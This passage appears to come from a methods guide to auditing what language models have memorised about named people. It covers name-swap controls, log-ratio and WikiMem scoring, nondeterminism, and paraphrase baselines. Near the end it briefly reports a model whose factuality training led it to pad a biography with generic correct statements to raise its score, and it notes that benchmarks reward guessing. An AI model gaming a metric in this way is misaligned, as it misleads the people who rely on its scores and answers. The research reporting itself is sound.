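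A correct answer at high overlap may still come from memory, because people with predictable addresses appear in training data too. The study shows only that such an answer doesn't prove memorization. A few correct answers at low overlap are better candidates for memorization. The largest model reproduced a Belarusian email address with an overlap of zero, an English phone number with an overlap of 0.20, and a Swedish phone number with an overlap of 0.33.

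The models were also old and small by the standards of 2026. The three multilingual ones had between 560 million and 13 billion parameters, and the fourth, GPT-J-6B, dates from 2021. In the experiment with preceding text, the smallest multilingual model produced 111 correct email addresses and the largest produced 527, although the average overlap stayed at about 0.9. Much larger models may have memorised more, so the low rates may not hold for them. The formula also doesn't detect every hint in a name. "Jean Marais" and "French" have almost no letters in common, so the overlap would be low even though the name suggests the answer.

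### First names with a famous owner

Some first names are so closely linked to one celebrity that a model may treat anyone with the name as that person. *You are grounded!* (Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord, 2020) tested whether several models would follow a first name with a famous surname. When "Donald" came after a phrase about a CNN report, GPT-2 XL gave "Trump" a 99.0% probability of being the next word. After "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald", the probability was still 34.1%, although few people would introduce the president that way. For "Hillary", the probability of "Clinton" was 91.6% after the news phrase and 46.5% after the introduction.

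The wording could also affect which celebrity's surname the model produced. "Marco" led to "Rubio" after the phrase about CNN, but to "Polo" after one about a new biography. "Benjamin" switched from "Netanyahu" to "Franklin". The training data mattered too. Given the news phrase, GPT-2 XL, trained on web pages, produced the celebrity's surname for 62.0% of people prominent in the news. The original GPT, trained on fiction, did so for 7.0%.

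The association also affected longer texts. Shwartz and colleagues had the models continue sentences such as "Donald is a" 50 times for each first name, then removed the name and trained a simple program to tell which of two names of the same gender a text was about. For GPT-2 XL, the program's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, averaged 0.549 across all names but reached 0.922 for Donald and 0.966 for Bernie. The texts about Donald were also unusually negative, with an average negative sentiment score of 0.546, compared with 0.331 for all names.

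If a model writes something hostile about an unknown Donald Olsen, it may be drawing on knowledge of a different person named Donald. Changing the name to "Peter Olsen" would then remove the hostility, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the model had information about Olsen. A control that keeps the first name, such as "Donald Berg", would avoid this error.

Shwartz and colleagues also tested whether such associations interfere with reading. They wrote 26 short passages with questions, each with slots for two names, and swapped the names. Suppose Hillary lends Karen a book and the question is who has it now. A model that understands the passage should pick the borrower in both versions. Its answer flips if it picks the borrower in one version and the lender in the other.

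Five models trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, flipped their answers in 7.3% to 15.7% of cases. One of them, a large version of RoBERTa, did so in 34.6% of cases when one of the names was Hillary. The same model flipped in only 2.5% of cases when trained on Winogrande, a set of puzzles about which person or thing a pronoun refers to. With additional training on school reading exercises, this rate fell to 0.2%. Shwartz and colleagues suggest that Winogrande helped because many of its examples use names that refer to nobody in particular.

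That explanation is plausible but untested, because the two kinds of training differ in other ways and the passages needed slight changes for the Winogrande models. Some flips may also reflect poor reading. The smaller RoBERTa had the highest flip rate and answered only 49.6% of the questions correctly. But reading ability cannot fully explain the flip rates, since a small version of XLNet, another model of the period, did only slightly better on the questions and had the lowest flip rate of the five.

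The study covered English-language models and mostly common American names, many of them stereotypically white, so it doesn't show how models treat rare names. There is also some evidence that a first name alone now has less influence. In Wang and Song's experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna never gave a celebrity's occupation to a control name that shared only the first name. That result concerns only claims about occupation, and a first name could still have subtler effects on tone.

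### An unknown name with the same cues

Replacing a person's name with matched names unknown to the model can show whether it is guessing from the name. For Daniel Ceccaldi, the replacements could combine "Daniel" with several invented Italian surnames. If the model answers "Italian" for all of them and for Ceccaldi, as BERT probably would, it is guessing from the name. If it answers "French" for Ceccaldi but "Italian" for the others, it has almost certainly learned something about him.

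Ceccaldi is a much better test case than Jean Marais because the name "Ceccaldi" suggests the wrong answer. For Marais, the controls would also produce "French".

The hints that the control must preserve depend on the claim. For a claim about character or reputation, if the person shares a first name with someone famous, the control should keep that first name. For an email address, the tester needs to compare the pattern, because the exact letters will change with the name. If the model produces "firstname.surname" at Gmail for both the target person and invented people, a correct address is no evidence that the model remembered it.

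The tester also has to make sure the control is unknown to the model. Luo and colleagues could do this by searching mC4, since their models' training data is public. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can run such a search, so invented names are the safest choice.

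## Scoring one claim about one person

A name swap often changes how likely a claim is without changing the answer, so a tester needs a number for the size of the change. The usual choice is a log-ratio, which compares the claim's probability after the target person's name with its average probability after the control names:

score = log₂ [ P(claim | target name) ÷ average P(claim | control name) ]

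The score is in bits, and each extra bit doubles the ratio. A score of zero means the claim is equally likely for the target and the controls. A positive score means the claim is more likely for the target, and if the controls match well, knowledge of the person is the best explanation. A negative score means the target's name makes the claim less likely, which can also come from knowledge of the person. For example, if a model has learned that Daniel Ceccaldi's native language was French, it might give "Italian" a probability of 0.05 for him and 0.80 for other Daniels with Italian surnames, so "Italian" would score −4 bits.

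Here are two claims about an imaginary musician, with invented probabilities:

| Claim | Target name | Every control name | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is a cellist" | 0.30 | 0.03 | 10 | 3.3 bits |
| "lives in the United States" | 0.70 | 0.55 | 1.27 | 0.35 bits |

The model is more than twice as likely to produce the claim about the United States as it is to produce "cellist", but it would make the claim about the United States almost as often for anyone with a similar name. Even with a probability of 1, that claim would score only 0.86 bits. "Cellist" is much better evidence that the model has information about this musician.

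The ratio doesn't show how likely the claim is. Probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.00001 also give 3.3 bits, although the model would make the claim in only about one in 10,000 answers. A tester should report the probabilities next to the score.

When the probabilities for the control names differ widely, the score depends on how the tester averages them. Suppose the model gives "cellist" probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.088 for three control names, perhaps because the third shares a surname with a real cellist. Their average is 0.03, so the score is still 3.3 bits. If the tester averages the logarithms instead, the high probability has less influence and the score rises to 6.1 bits. Comparing the target with only the highest control gives 1.8 bits, the most cautious of the three scores.

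Scores of this kind are older than language models. Pointwise mutual information compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example of "drink" and "coffee", which score highly. *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models* (2023) applied a similar ratio to facts. It divides an answer's probability when the prompt names the subject by its probability when the prompt doesn't. It then combines this with a matching ratio for the relation, such as "was born in". Leaving the subject out controls for the wording but not for the form of the name.

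Long claims need some care because the log-ratios of their tokens add up. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) compares a claim's probability after a prompt describing factual writing with its probability after one describing non-factual writing, then divides the result by the number of tokens. Dividing by length is risky in a name swap because extra words can lower the score without changing the fact being tested. If "cellist" contributes 3.3 bits and the other words nothing, a three-token claim scores 1.1 bits per token, while a twelve-token claim containing the same fact scores 0.28. Using short claims of similar form avoids this problem. The paper also averages over five wordings of its prompts, which would help in a name swap too.

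### How WikiMem scores a fact

WikiMem, Staufer's method, uses such a comparison to decide whether a model has memorised a fact. It covers 243 properties that Wikidata records for people, including occupation, spouse, blood type and criminal convictions. Each property has a plain sentence, such as "Jane's profession is biologist", and ten paraphrases of it. One language model wrote 50 candidate paraphrases for each sentence, and another ranked them by closeness of meaning and variety of wording to select the ten. Each property also has 100 alternative values taken at random from other people's entries, such as "nurse" and "carpenter" for occupation.

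To test whether a model has memorised that Jane Doe is a biologist, WikiMem does the following:

1. Put the true value and each of the 100 alternatives into one sentence.
2. Find the probability of each sentence with Jane Doe's name, with a generic subject ("This person") and with scrambled versions of her name ("Enaj Doe", "Jane Eod").
3. Calculate a score for each value from these probabilities and rank the values.
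4. Count the fact as memorised for that sentence if a true value comes first.
5. Repeat with the other ten sentences.

If someone has two occupations, either may come first. Very similar values, such as "English" and "British English", count as the same.

The score for a value v is:

s(h, v) = [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h, v)] − α × average of [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h̃, v)]

Here h is the person's name, h₀ is the generic subject and h̃ is a scrambled name, and the average is over all the scrambled names. NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is minus the logarithm of the sentence's probability, so more likely sentences have a lower NLL. The first bracket measures how much more likely the value is for Jane Doe than for "this person". The second makes the same comparison for the scrambled names, and α sets how much of the result to subtract.

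### The generic subject cancels out

Staufer set α to 1. The formula then becomes:

s(h, v) = NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h, v) − NLL(h₀, v) + average NLL(h̃, v)

s(h, v) = average NLL(h̃, v) − NLL(h, v)

The generic subject's term is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out of every score. Each score is therefore a log-ratio between the real name and the scrambled ones, with the logarithms averaged over the scrambled names.

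In the invented cellist example, let the probability of "cellist" be 0.30 for the target, 0.03 for the scrambled names and 0.01 for "this person". The brackets are then 4.9 and 1.6 bits, and the score is 3.3. If the probability for "this person" were 0.001, the brackets would be 8.2 and 4.9 bits, but the score would still be 3.3. The generic subject would affect the score only with a different weight, such as α = 0.5, where it would count as much as the scrambled names.

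WikiMem as published is therefore a name-swap test whose only controls are scrambled names. These control for the wording, because the rest of the sentence stays the same. But if the model doesn't treat a scrambled name as a name, there is no second baseline to use.

A tester can't read a single WikiMem score as a log-ratio for the claim, because the NLL covers the whole sentence, including the name, and "Enaj Doe" is a much less likely string than "Jane Doe". When the name comes before the value, this adds the same amount to every value's score. The ranking stays the same, but only the differences between the values' scores are meaningful.

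### The strength score

For a fact that comes first, WikiMem also calculates how clearly it wins. Each value's lead is its score minus the best score among its rivals, so every value except the winner has a negative lead. The strength is:

strength = (lead of the true value − mean of all leads) ÷ standard deviation of all leads

Suppose there are only four values, with scores of 5, 2, 1 and 0 bits, and the true value scores 5. The leads are 3, −3, −4 and −5, with a mean of −2.25 and a standard deviation of 3.1. The true value's lead is 5.25 above the mean, so the strength is 5.25 ÷ 3.1, or 1.7.

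Dividing all four scores by ten leaves the strength at 1.7, even though a log-ratio of 5 bits means the true value is 32 times as likely as under the control names, and one of 0.5 bits means it is only 1.4 times as likely. Staufer found that average strength rose from 2.73 for Pythia-410M, the smallest model, to 3.77 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and suggested that larger models encode facts with greater certainty. The measure supports the narrower conclusion that the true value stood out more from its rivals.

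### Results for 200 people

Staufer tested 15 open models, ranging from 410 million to 70 billion parameters, on 100 well-known and 100 lesser-known people. The test used five of the 243 properties: occupation, language, place of birth, gender and citizenship. Every model did better on the well-known people. For example, Mistral 7B ranked a true value first in 29.0% of sentences about well-known people and 13.5% of sentences about lesser-known people. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 38.8% and 22.4%.

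Larger models didn't always score higher. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 18.7% for lesser-known people, lower than the 8-billion-parameter version. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, scored 19.4% and 6.9%, and it had no memorised facts for 46 of the 100 lesser-known people. Staufer put a few of the failed questions to it by hand, with hints from Wikipedia, and got only generalities. One possible reason is that its developer had filtered the training data.

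These percentages are shares of sentences, so a fact that comes first in five of its eleven sentences contributes 45%. Staufer also describes a stricter rule that counts a fact only if all eleven sentences succeed. Under a lenient rule that accepts a fact if any one sentence succeeds, Llama 3.1 8B passed more than 80% of the time on every property for well-known people. Staufer notes that the lenient rule may suit European data protection law better, since the law's test is whether someone could retrieve the data by reasonably foreseeable means.

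Luck alone cannot explain a rate of 80%. A random ranking would put one true value first among 101 about 1% of the time, and at least once in eleven independent tries about 10% of the time. A more serious worry is that the model may be guessing from the name, because eleven sentences give it eleven chances to guess correctly. Applying the lenient rule to invented people would show how often this happens, but all 200 of Staufer's subjects were real.

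### Weak points in the method

Scrambled names lose some of the original's cultural cues, so WikiMem can count a guess as memory. A model that guesses "French" for Jean Marais may not do so for "Naej Siaram", which would give "French" a high score. Light scrambling can instead lower the score for a fact the model has memorised, because the model may still recognise the person. A diagram in Staufer and Morehouse (2026), *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, uses "Herry Patter" as a variant of Harry Potter, and a capable model would probably recognise him.

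Random alternatives can also let a model score well by guessing. For a Finnish footballer, most of the 100 alternative birthplaces will be outside Finland, so a model that recognises only that the name is Finnish could still rank the right town first. Using alternatives from the same country would make the test harder and fairer.

Staufer and Morehouse showed how much the scoring matters when they reran WikiMem alongside a version they had adapted for commercial chatbots. They ran both on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, with the same 100 well-known people. The adapted version asks the model to complete word fragments, and its only baseline is a generic "Person". The table gives the percentage of sentences in which each method counted the fact as memorised.

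| Property | WikiMem | Adapted version |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 5.6 | 53.9 |
| Citizenship | 37.2 | 53.1 |
| Languages spoken | 39.4 | 53.9 |
| Place of birth | 77.0 | 41.9 |
| Occupation | 77.6 | 64.8 |
| All five | 47.4 | 53.5 |

Staufer had attributed the low figure for gender to safety training, but that is hard to reconcile with 53.9% from the same model. The formula is a likelier reason. "Male" is already probable for most men's names and their variants, so the real name can hardly raise its probability, and a rare alternative that doubles from 0.001 to 0.002 will outrank it. Place of birth and occupation are harder to guess, so knowledge of the person can raise the probability of the correct answer more. The two methods differ in other ways, so the choice of baseline may not account for the whole gap.

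Wording affects both methods. WikiMem takes its values from Wikidata, whose labels can sound unnatural in a sentence, and a model may prefer a wrong value because it fits the grammar better. It may also favour "mathematician" where Wikidata has "logician". In the adapted version, the model correctly completed "mi" as "Mikkeli" when asked for the birthplace of the Finnish goalkeeper Jussi Jääskeläinen. Mikkeli ranked much lower when the sentence had "birth location" instead.

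Adding context lowered memorisation rates and strengths for every model, which is surprising because earlier work had found that context helps to extract personal data. Staufer put up to four facts before the sentence. For instance, a question about how many children the rapper 50 Cent has came after his citizenship, birthplace and occupation. Staufer attributes the drop to context making more continuations plausible, which spreads the probability more thinly.

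Context can also shrink a log-ratio by raising the claim's probability for the control names. If the prompt adds that the musician plays in an orchestra, the probability of "cellist" might rise from 0.30 to 0.40 for the target and from 0.03 to 0.20 for the controls. The score would drop from 3.3 bits to 1 even though the model's knowledge of the musician hasn't changed. Some context may still be necessary when several people share a name. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* that "Jane Doe from Stuttgart" is easier to identify than "Jane Doe" but may invite stereotypes about people from Stuttgart. A tester who adds such a detail should also add it to the control prompts.

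### Models that give no probabilities

WikiMem needs the probability of a sentence the tester has written, which commercial chatbots generally don't provide. Of the five that Staufer and Morehouse tested, GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 2.0 gave probabilities for their own answers, while GPT-5, Grok-3 and Command A returned only text.

The simplest substitute is to ask the same question many times, with the randomness of the answers switched on, and count. If "cellist" appears in 30 of 100 answers for the target and 30 of 1,000 for ten control names, the estimated score is again 3.3 bits. If it never appears for the controls, the ratio is infinite. A common remedy is to add half an answer to each count and one to each total:

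estimated probability = (answers with the claim + 0.5) ÷ (answers + 1)

With 30 of 100 answers for the target and none of 100 for the controls, this gives 5.9 bits. With none of 1,000 for the controls, it gives 9.2 bits. The difference comes entirely from the number of control questions, so the tester should publish the counts. The tester needs a significance test to judge whether a gap between two counts could be due to chance.

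Staufer and Morehouse used word fragments instead. Their tool gives the model an unfinished sentence, such as "Harry Potter's residence is Ho", and asks it to correct the last word. The tool tries the first two letters of the true value and 20 random pairs of letters, each in up to five phrasings. For models that return only text, each completion counts as one vote, unless the model gives the same completion when "Person" replaces the name. This exception discards some correct answers because they are common.

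The fragments also reveal part of the answer, so a model may be able to get from "mi" and a Finnish name to "Mikkeli" without knowing who Jääskeläinen is. The random pairs hardly checked for such guessing, since the share of memorised facts for Llama 3.1 8B was 53.0% without them and 53.5% with 20. The proper control is a set of invented Finnish names, each paired with the same two letters.

Staufer and Morehouse tested 100 invented names, and most models' answers were less consistent for these than for famous people. But they had combined first names and surnames from different countries to make sure nobody had the name, so these controls don't match any real person's apparent origin. The models also had some persistent default answers, such as "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for phone numbers. For famous people's phone numbers, GPT-4o's answers nearly all converged on one value,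 with an average confidence of 0.83, but its precision was only 0.16. Consistent answers under one name therefore can't replace a comparison between names.

The same problem affects their results for ordinary people. Among 303 residents of the European Union, GPT-4o got 11 of 50 characteristics right at least 60% of the time, including native language (77.8%) and eye colour (74.3%). Staufer and Morehouse take its success with less common traits, such as blue eyes, as a sign that it wasn't simply guessing the majority answer. It could still have guessed from names, since blue eyes are more likely for someone with a Scandinavian name, or from the letters "bl", which some prompts contained. In the same data, Staufer and colleagues found that accuracy was 50.3% for participants who thought their name revealed their background and 28.4% for those who didn't. Matched control names would have helped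 separate such guesses from memory.

Multiple choice is another option. *PromptNCE* (2026) asks a model to pick the true label from a list that includes random wrong ones. In theory, the probability of choosing label i depends only on how much likelier the subject makes each label than it is in general:

P(choose i) = rᵢ ÷ (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K), where r = P(label | subject) ÷ P(label)

If the musician's name makes "cellist" ten times as likely and leaves three other occupations unchanged, an ideal model picks "cellist" from the four with a probability of 10/13, or 0.77. Real models will depart from this, and the general frequency of a label doesn't control for cues in the form of the name. The tester therefore has to give the model the same list with the control names.

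### Scoring a biography

An answer to "Who is this person?" may contain dozens of claims, and a single score for the whole text would mix them. The usual first step is to split the answer into short statements with one fact each. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence saying that a man was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia. The sentence splits into a true statement about his birth date and a false one about his birthplace.

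Yeh and colleagues labelled 18,785 words and phrases in 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, and 15% were false. Errors became more common towards the end of a sentence, rising from 9% in the first six words to 36% in the last six. Low probability was a poor guide to which items were false. When Llama 3 8B calculated the probabilities, a false item had a lower probability than a correct one 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A method that also took account of keywords, word frequency and doubts about earlier words rated the false item as more suspicious 78% of the time. Even this method only assesses whether a claim is true, and a true claim may still be a template answer.

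To test whether claims are person-grounded, the tester can request several biographies of the target and of each control person, split each one into claims, and count how many biographies contain each claim. The table shows invented counts for 20 biographies of the musician and 200 biographies in total of ten control people. The scores use the same correction for zero counts as before.

| Claim | Target (of 20) | Controls (of 200) | Score |
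|---|---|---|---|
| is a professional cellist | 17 | 2 | 6.1 bits |
| has had a varied career | 16 | 158 | 0.0 bits |
| won a prize in Leipzig in 2011 | 1 | 0 | 4.8 bits |

The Leipzig prize scores well but is probably invented. A model that makes up details will make up different ones each time, so hardly any will recur in the biographies for the control names. A claim should therefore recur in the target's own biographies before its absence from the control biographies counts as evidence that the model knows the person.

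The tester also needs a rule for deciding when two claims are the same. Staufer and Morehouse used software to match answers with Wikidata, and it rejected "doctorate" for the American diplomat Susan Rice because the database had "Doctor of Philosophy". It also rejected "Japan" as the residence of the artist Hokusai because the database had Uraga, which is in Japan. In a name swap, if the matching is too loose, "cellist" and "violinist" count as the same claim, and the control names will appear to share the target's claim. Matching that is too strict separates "plays the cello" from "is a cellist", so neither recurs often enough. The tester should fix the rule in advance and apply it without knowing which biographies belong to the target.

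*Core* (2024) lists examples of claims that fit everybody, such as the statement that the footballer Adil Rami "has some reputation", and uses such claims as a baseline when it scores biographies. They would all pass a fact check, but they score near zero on a name-swap test.

Filler that isn't about the person is harder to catch. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes a model whose training rewarded factual claims. When asked for a biography of Mindy Smith, it produced statements about garden designers in general, such as that they consider the soil. These were correct and raised its factuality score. A name swap would also give them a high score if the model wrote about garden design only when asked about Smith. The tester should remove such sentences before counting and score the claim behind them, that Smith is a garden designer.

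## Telling the effect of a name from ordinary instability

A language model's answer can change after a name swap for reasons that have little to do with the name. Almost any edit to a prompt shifts the probabilities of the possible answers, and even the same prompt can produce different answers on two runs. This instability is the second major source of false positives, after name-form cues, which let a model guess from a name's spelling or sound.

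### Different answers to the same prompt

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes an experiment with Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba. The researchers entered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 of the 1,000 responses gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

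The cause was rounding. A computer with limited precision gets slightly different totals when it adds the same numbers in a different order, and the order depends on how many requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. When the researchers used software that fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the number and version of the processors also matter, especially for models that reason at length before answering, because a small early difference can change the reasoning that follows.

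Queens is part of New York City, so both birthplaces are correct. But a tester who ran each prompt only once could mistake a difference like this for the effect of an edit. Running the unchanged prompt several times shows how much variation to expect.

### Names that change the answer to a sum

A name can affect answers that have nothing to do with people. Goodarzi, Kagita and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Robustness of Named Entity Replacements for In-Context Learning* using few-shot prompts, which put a few worked examples before the real question. They replaced names in the examples, the question or both. The two models they tested, Flan-T5-XL (three billion parameters) and GPT-J (six billion), are small by current standards.

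One question was how many loaves a bakery sells in the afternoon if it makes 60, sells two thirds of them in the morning and sells half of the rest in the afternoon. The correct answer is 10. Although the question contains no names, Flan-T5-XL answered 40 when a boy in the worked examples was called Jason and 10 when he was called Douglas.

Across several sets of puzzles, the choice of name shifted accuracy by between −2.7 and +8.0 percentage points. The name alone probably doesn't account for all of the 8.0-point gain. On that set of puzzles, accuracy with even the worst replacement name was 2.6 points higher than with the original names, so some of the gain may have come from using one name throughout the prompt. On the arithmetic test questions, accuracy changed by less than a point.

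Goodarzi and colleagues could not explain why some names led to more accurate answers than others. Accuracy was unrelated to how common a name was, how many tokens it had or how predictable it made the prompt, and the best names differed from task to task. A control name may therefore shift the answer for no apparent reason, even if it matches the target's name in length and rarity.

### What else changes with an edit

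Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every test that edits one detail of a prompt has this problem, because the edit never changes only that detail. Changing a patient from male to female in the prompt also changes how common the words are, how they split into tokens and how they relate to the rest of the sentence. There are also several ways to make the change, such as writing "female" or replacing the pronouns, and each may affect the model differently. In causal inference, such an edit is called a compound treatment because it combines the change of interest with the wording used to make it.

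Medicine has a similar problem, since a patient who takes a drug also has the experience of taking a pill. Trials therefore give other patients a placebo. Yang and colleagues propose using a paraphrase as the placebo for prompts. A paraphrase changes the words but should not change the meaning, and therefore should not change the answer. Any change in the answer that it does cause is the paraphrase baseline.

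An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek answered 919 medical exam questions for which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. It changed 14.9% of its answers after a gender swap and 14.1% after a paraphrase of similar size. Without the paraphrase comparison, the first figure would look like a serious bias, but the gap is about seven questions and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27, meaning that a gap at least this large would be quite common if gender made no extra difference).

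A 70-billion-parameter model was steadier, with changes of 7.4% after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038), so gender probably did have some effect on the larger model, but one far smaller than 7.4%.

### Comparing a swap with a paraphrase

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Make the edit and count the share of tokens it changes.
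2. Have another model paraphrase the original prompt, changing a similar share of tokens.
3. Give the original, the edited prompt and the paraphrase to the model under test, and record the probability of each possible answer.
4. Measure how far the edit and the paraphrase each moved the probabilities.
5. Test whether the edit moved them further than the paraphrase did, over all the prompts.

The paraphrase needs to change as many tokens as the swap does, because rewording more tokens changes more answers. For one medical question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of reworded tokens rose from 5% to 60%. A paraphrase that rewords too much would hide a real effect of the swap, and one that rewords too little would exaggerate it. In one 58-token message, the gender swap changed a single token, so the matching paraphrase also changed one, turning "somewhat intense"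 into "fairly intense".

For the fourth step, Yang and colleagues recommend Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares two sets of probabilities. If P holds the probabilities before the edit and Q those after it, then:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

KL(P, M) = Σₖ P(k) × log₂ [P(k) ÷ M(k)]

Here k runs over the possible answers, and M is the average of P and Q. JSD is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common.

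Suppose the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, and "no" rises from 0.05 to 0.15. The averages are 0.90 and 0.10, the two KL terms are 0.024 and 0.018, and the JSD is 0.021. The flip rate, which is the share of answers that change, does not count this shift because the most likely answer is still "yes". It does count a fall from 0.51 to 0.49, even though the JSD for that is 0.0003, about 70 times smaller.

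Each prompt has one JSD for the edit and one for the paraphrase. A paired t-test subtracts the second from the first and checks whether the average difference is further above zero than chance would explain. Pairing helps because the model's answers to some questions are unstable under any edit, and the subtraction removes much of that instability.

A flip rate is a single number for the whole set of prompts, so it needs a different test, the bootstrap. A program draws a sample of 919 questions at random from the original 919, allowing repeats and keeping each question's edit and paraphrase results together. It then recalculates the gap between the two flip rates. It does this thousands of times, and the p-value is the share of samples in which the gap is zero or negative.

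Neither test shows which way the answers moved. For that, Yang and colleagues use regression:

Δᵢ = β × dᵢ + errorᵢ

The log-odds of an answer are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the alternative's. For prompt i, Δ is the answer's log-odds after the swap minus its log-odds after the paraphrase. The variable d is +1 for a swap from male to female and −1 for the reverse, so β is the average shift in log-odds caused by making the person female.

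These measures require the probability of each answer on a fixed list. If a chatbot returns only text, a tester can estimate those probabilities by asking each question repeatedly.

### Old findings against the new baseline

MedPerturb is a set of 100 patient descriptions with edits to gender and writing style. Its creators reported that these edits influenced language models more than human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis in 120 tests, covering two Llama 3.1 models, four kinds of edit, three yes-or-no questions about treatment and five measures of change. Only five tests showed a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing, after correction for the number of tests. All five involved the smaller model and an edit that added colourful language. Changing or removing the patient's gender had no significant effect in any test.

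This doesn't prove that gender had no effect, because 100 cases and a strict threshold make small effects hard to detect. As a check, the researchers swapped the gender and asked "Is this patient male?". The smaller model changed its answer in 87% of cases. The method detected this easily, but such a large effect is not a demanding test. The researchers learned more from simulations, in which JSD usually detected moderate effects that flip rates missed.

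Repeating the original prompt was a much weaker control than paraphrasing it. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers by more than they varied when the original prompt was repeated. Twelve of these 14 changes were not significant against the paraphrase baseline. The two tests used different statistics, which may partly explain why their results differed.

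Q-Pain is closer to a name swap, since it changes a patient's name, along with the stated race and gender, in questions about whether to give pain relief. With GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, Yang and colleagues found significant differences in 5 of 28 comparisons between groups. In four of the five, paraphrasing also had a significant effect, which casts doubt on race as the explanation but doesn't rule it out, since wording and race could both matter. The direct regression tests showed no significant effect of race beyond that of a paraphrase, but they compared Black and Asian men with white men, and neither pair was among the five.

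A baseline can also be too strict if it ignores direction. In DiscrimEval, a set of decisions about people, describing the person as Black rather than white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00. Yet none of the benchmark's 14 comparisons of race, gender or age showed a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase. Suppose paraphrasing moves some answers up by one unit and others down by one, while changing the race moves every answer up by one. JSD would be about the same for both edits, although only the change of race would have a consistent effect. The log-ratio score for a single claim avoids this problem because it has a sign.

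Yang and colleagues used this method to find a real effect in 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses. They swapped the gendered words and asked two Qwen3 models for each person's profession. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 38%. This rarely changed the answer, because the models assigned one profession a very high probability for most biographies. For the larger model, swapping gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did.

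### A second baseline for claims about people

A paraphrase is probably not a sufficient baseline for claims about people. This is an inference from the reasoning of Yang and colleagues, who did not test it. A paraphrase keeps the same name, so it can't show what happens merely because the name in the prompt is different.

Swapping the name can change a model's answer far more than paraphrasing the question does, even when the model has no information about either person. For example, a model might always give 14 March as the birthday of an invented nurse, Karin Söderqvist, and 2 August for another invented nurse, Elin Hallqvist, however the tester words the question.

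The remedy is to replace one well-matched unknown name with another and measure that change too.

| Comparison | What could change the answer |
|---|---|
| The same prompt, run again | random choice of tokens, rounding |
| The same name in a reworded prompt | the above, and the wording |
| One unknown name for another | random choice, rounding, the spelling of the names, and facts invented for each name |
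| The target's name for an unknown one | all of these except the wording, and knowledge of the target person |

If replacing the target's name changes the answers more than replacing one unknown name with another, knowledge of the target is a likely explanation. This comparison fails for birthdays because two unknown names may already produce entirely different dates. Their JSD is then 1, the maximum, so replacing a known person's name can't produce a larger difference.

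The tester should choose the claim before seeing the model's answers, ideally from a reference work. For example, Astrid Lindgren's birthday was 14 November. If a model gives that date in 95% of its answers about her and 0.3% of its answers about invented Swedish women, the score is 8.3 bits, and the model is very unlikely to have made the date up.

If no reference work covers a private person, the tester has to start from the claim the model makes most often, and "14 March" would score highly for Karin Söderqvist too. To allow for this, the tester can treat each control name as the target in turn, find its most frequent claim and score that claim against all the other names. With 19 control names, a target about whom the model knows nothing would have the highest score about one time in 20. Ranking first is therefore moderately good evidence that the model knows about the target, provided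 the names are well matched.

### Facts invented for one name

Real models do invent details of this kind. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also reports asking three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", while ChatGPT gave a title about online algorithms and Llama one about learning and playing games. All three titles and years were wrong, but the titles suit a machine learning researcher like Kalai. The models may well have learned his field and made up the rest. A name swap would probably change the titles too, so the title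 would seem to rest on knowledge of Kalai as much as the field does.

Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to the lack of any pattern in birthdays. A model can learn spelling rules from examples, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. They calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from its initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of birthdays that appear once can be used to estimate how many don't appear at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

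Later training could teach models to answer "I don't know", but nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for that answer. A model that guesses a date will sometimes be right, so it scores higher on these benchmarks than one that declines to guess. When no date is much more likely than the others, even a slight association with the spelling of a name could determine which one the model produces. That would explain why an invented date can be specific to a name.

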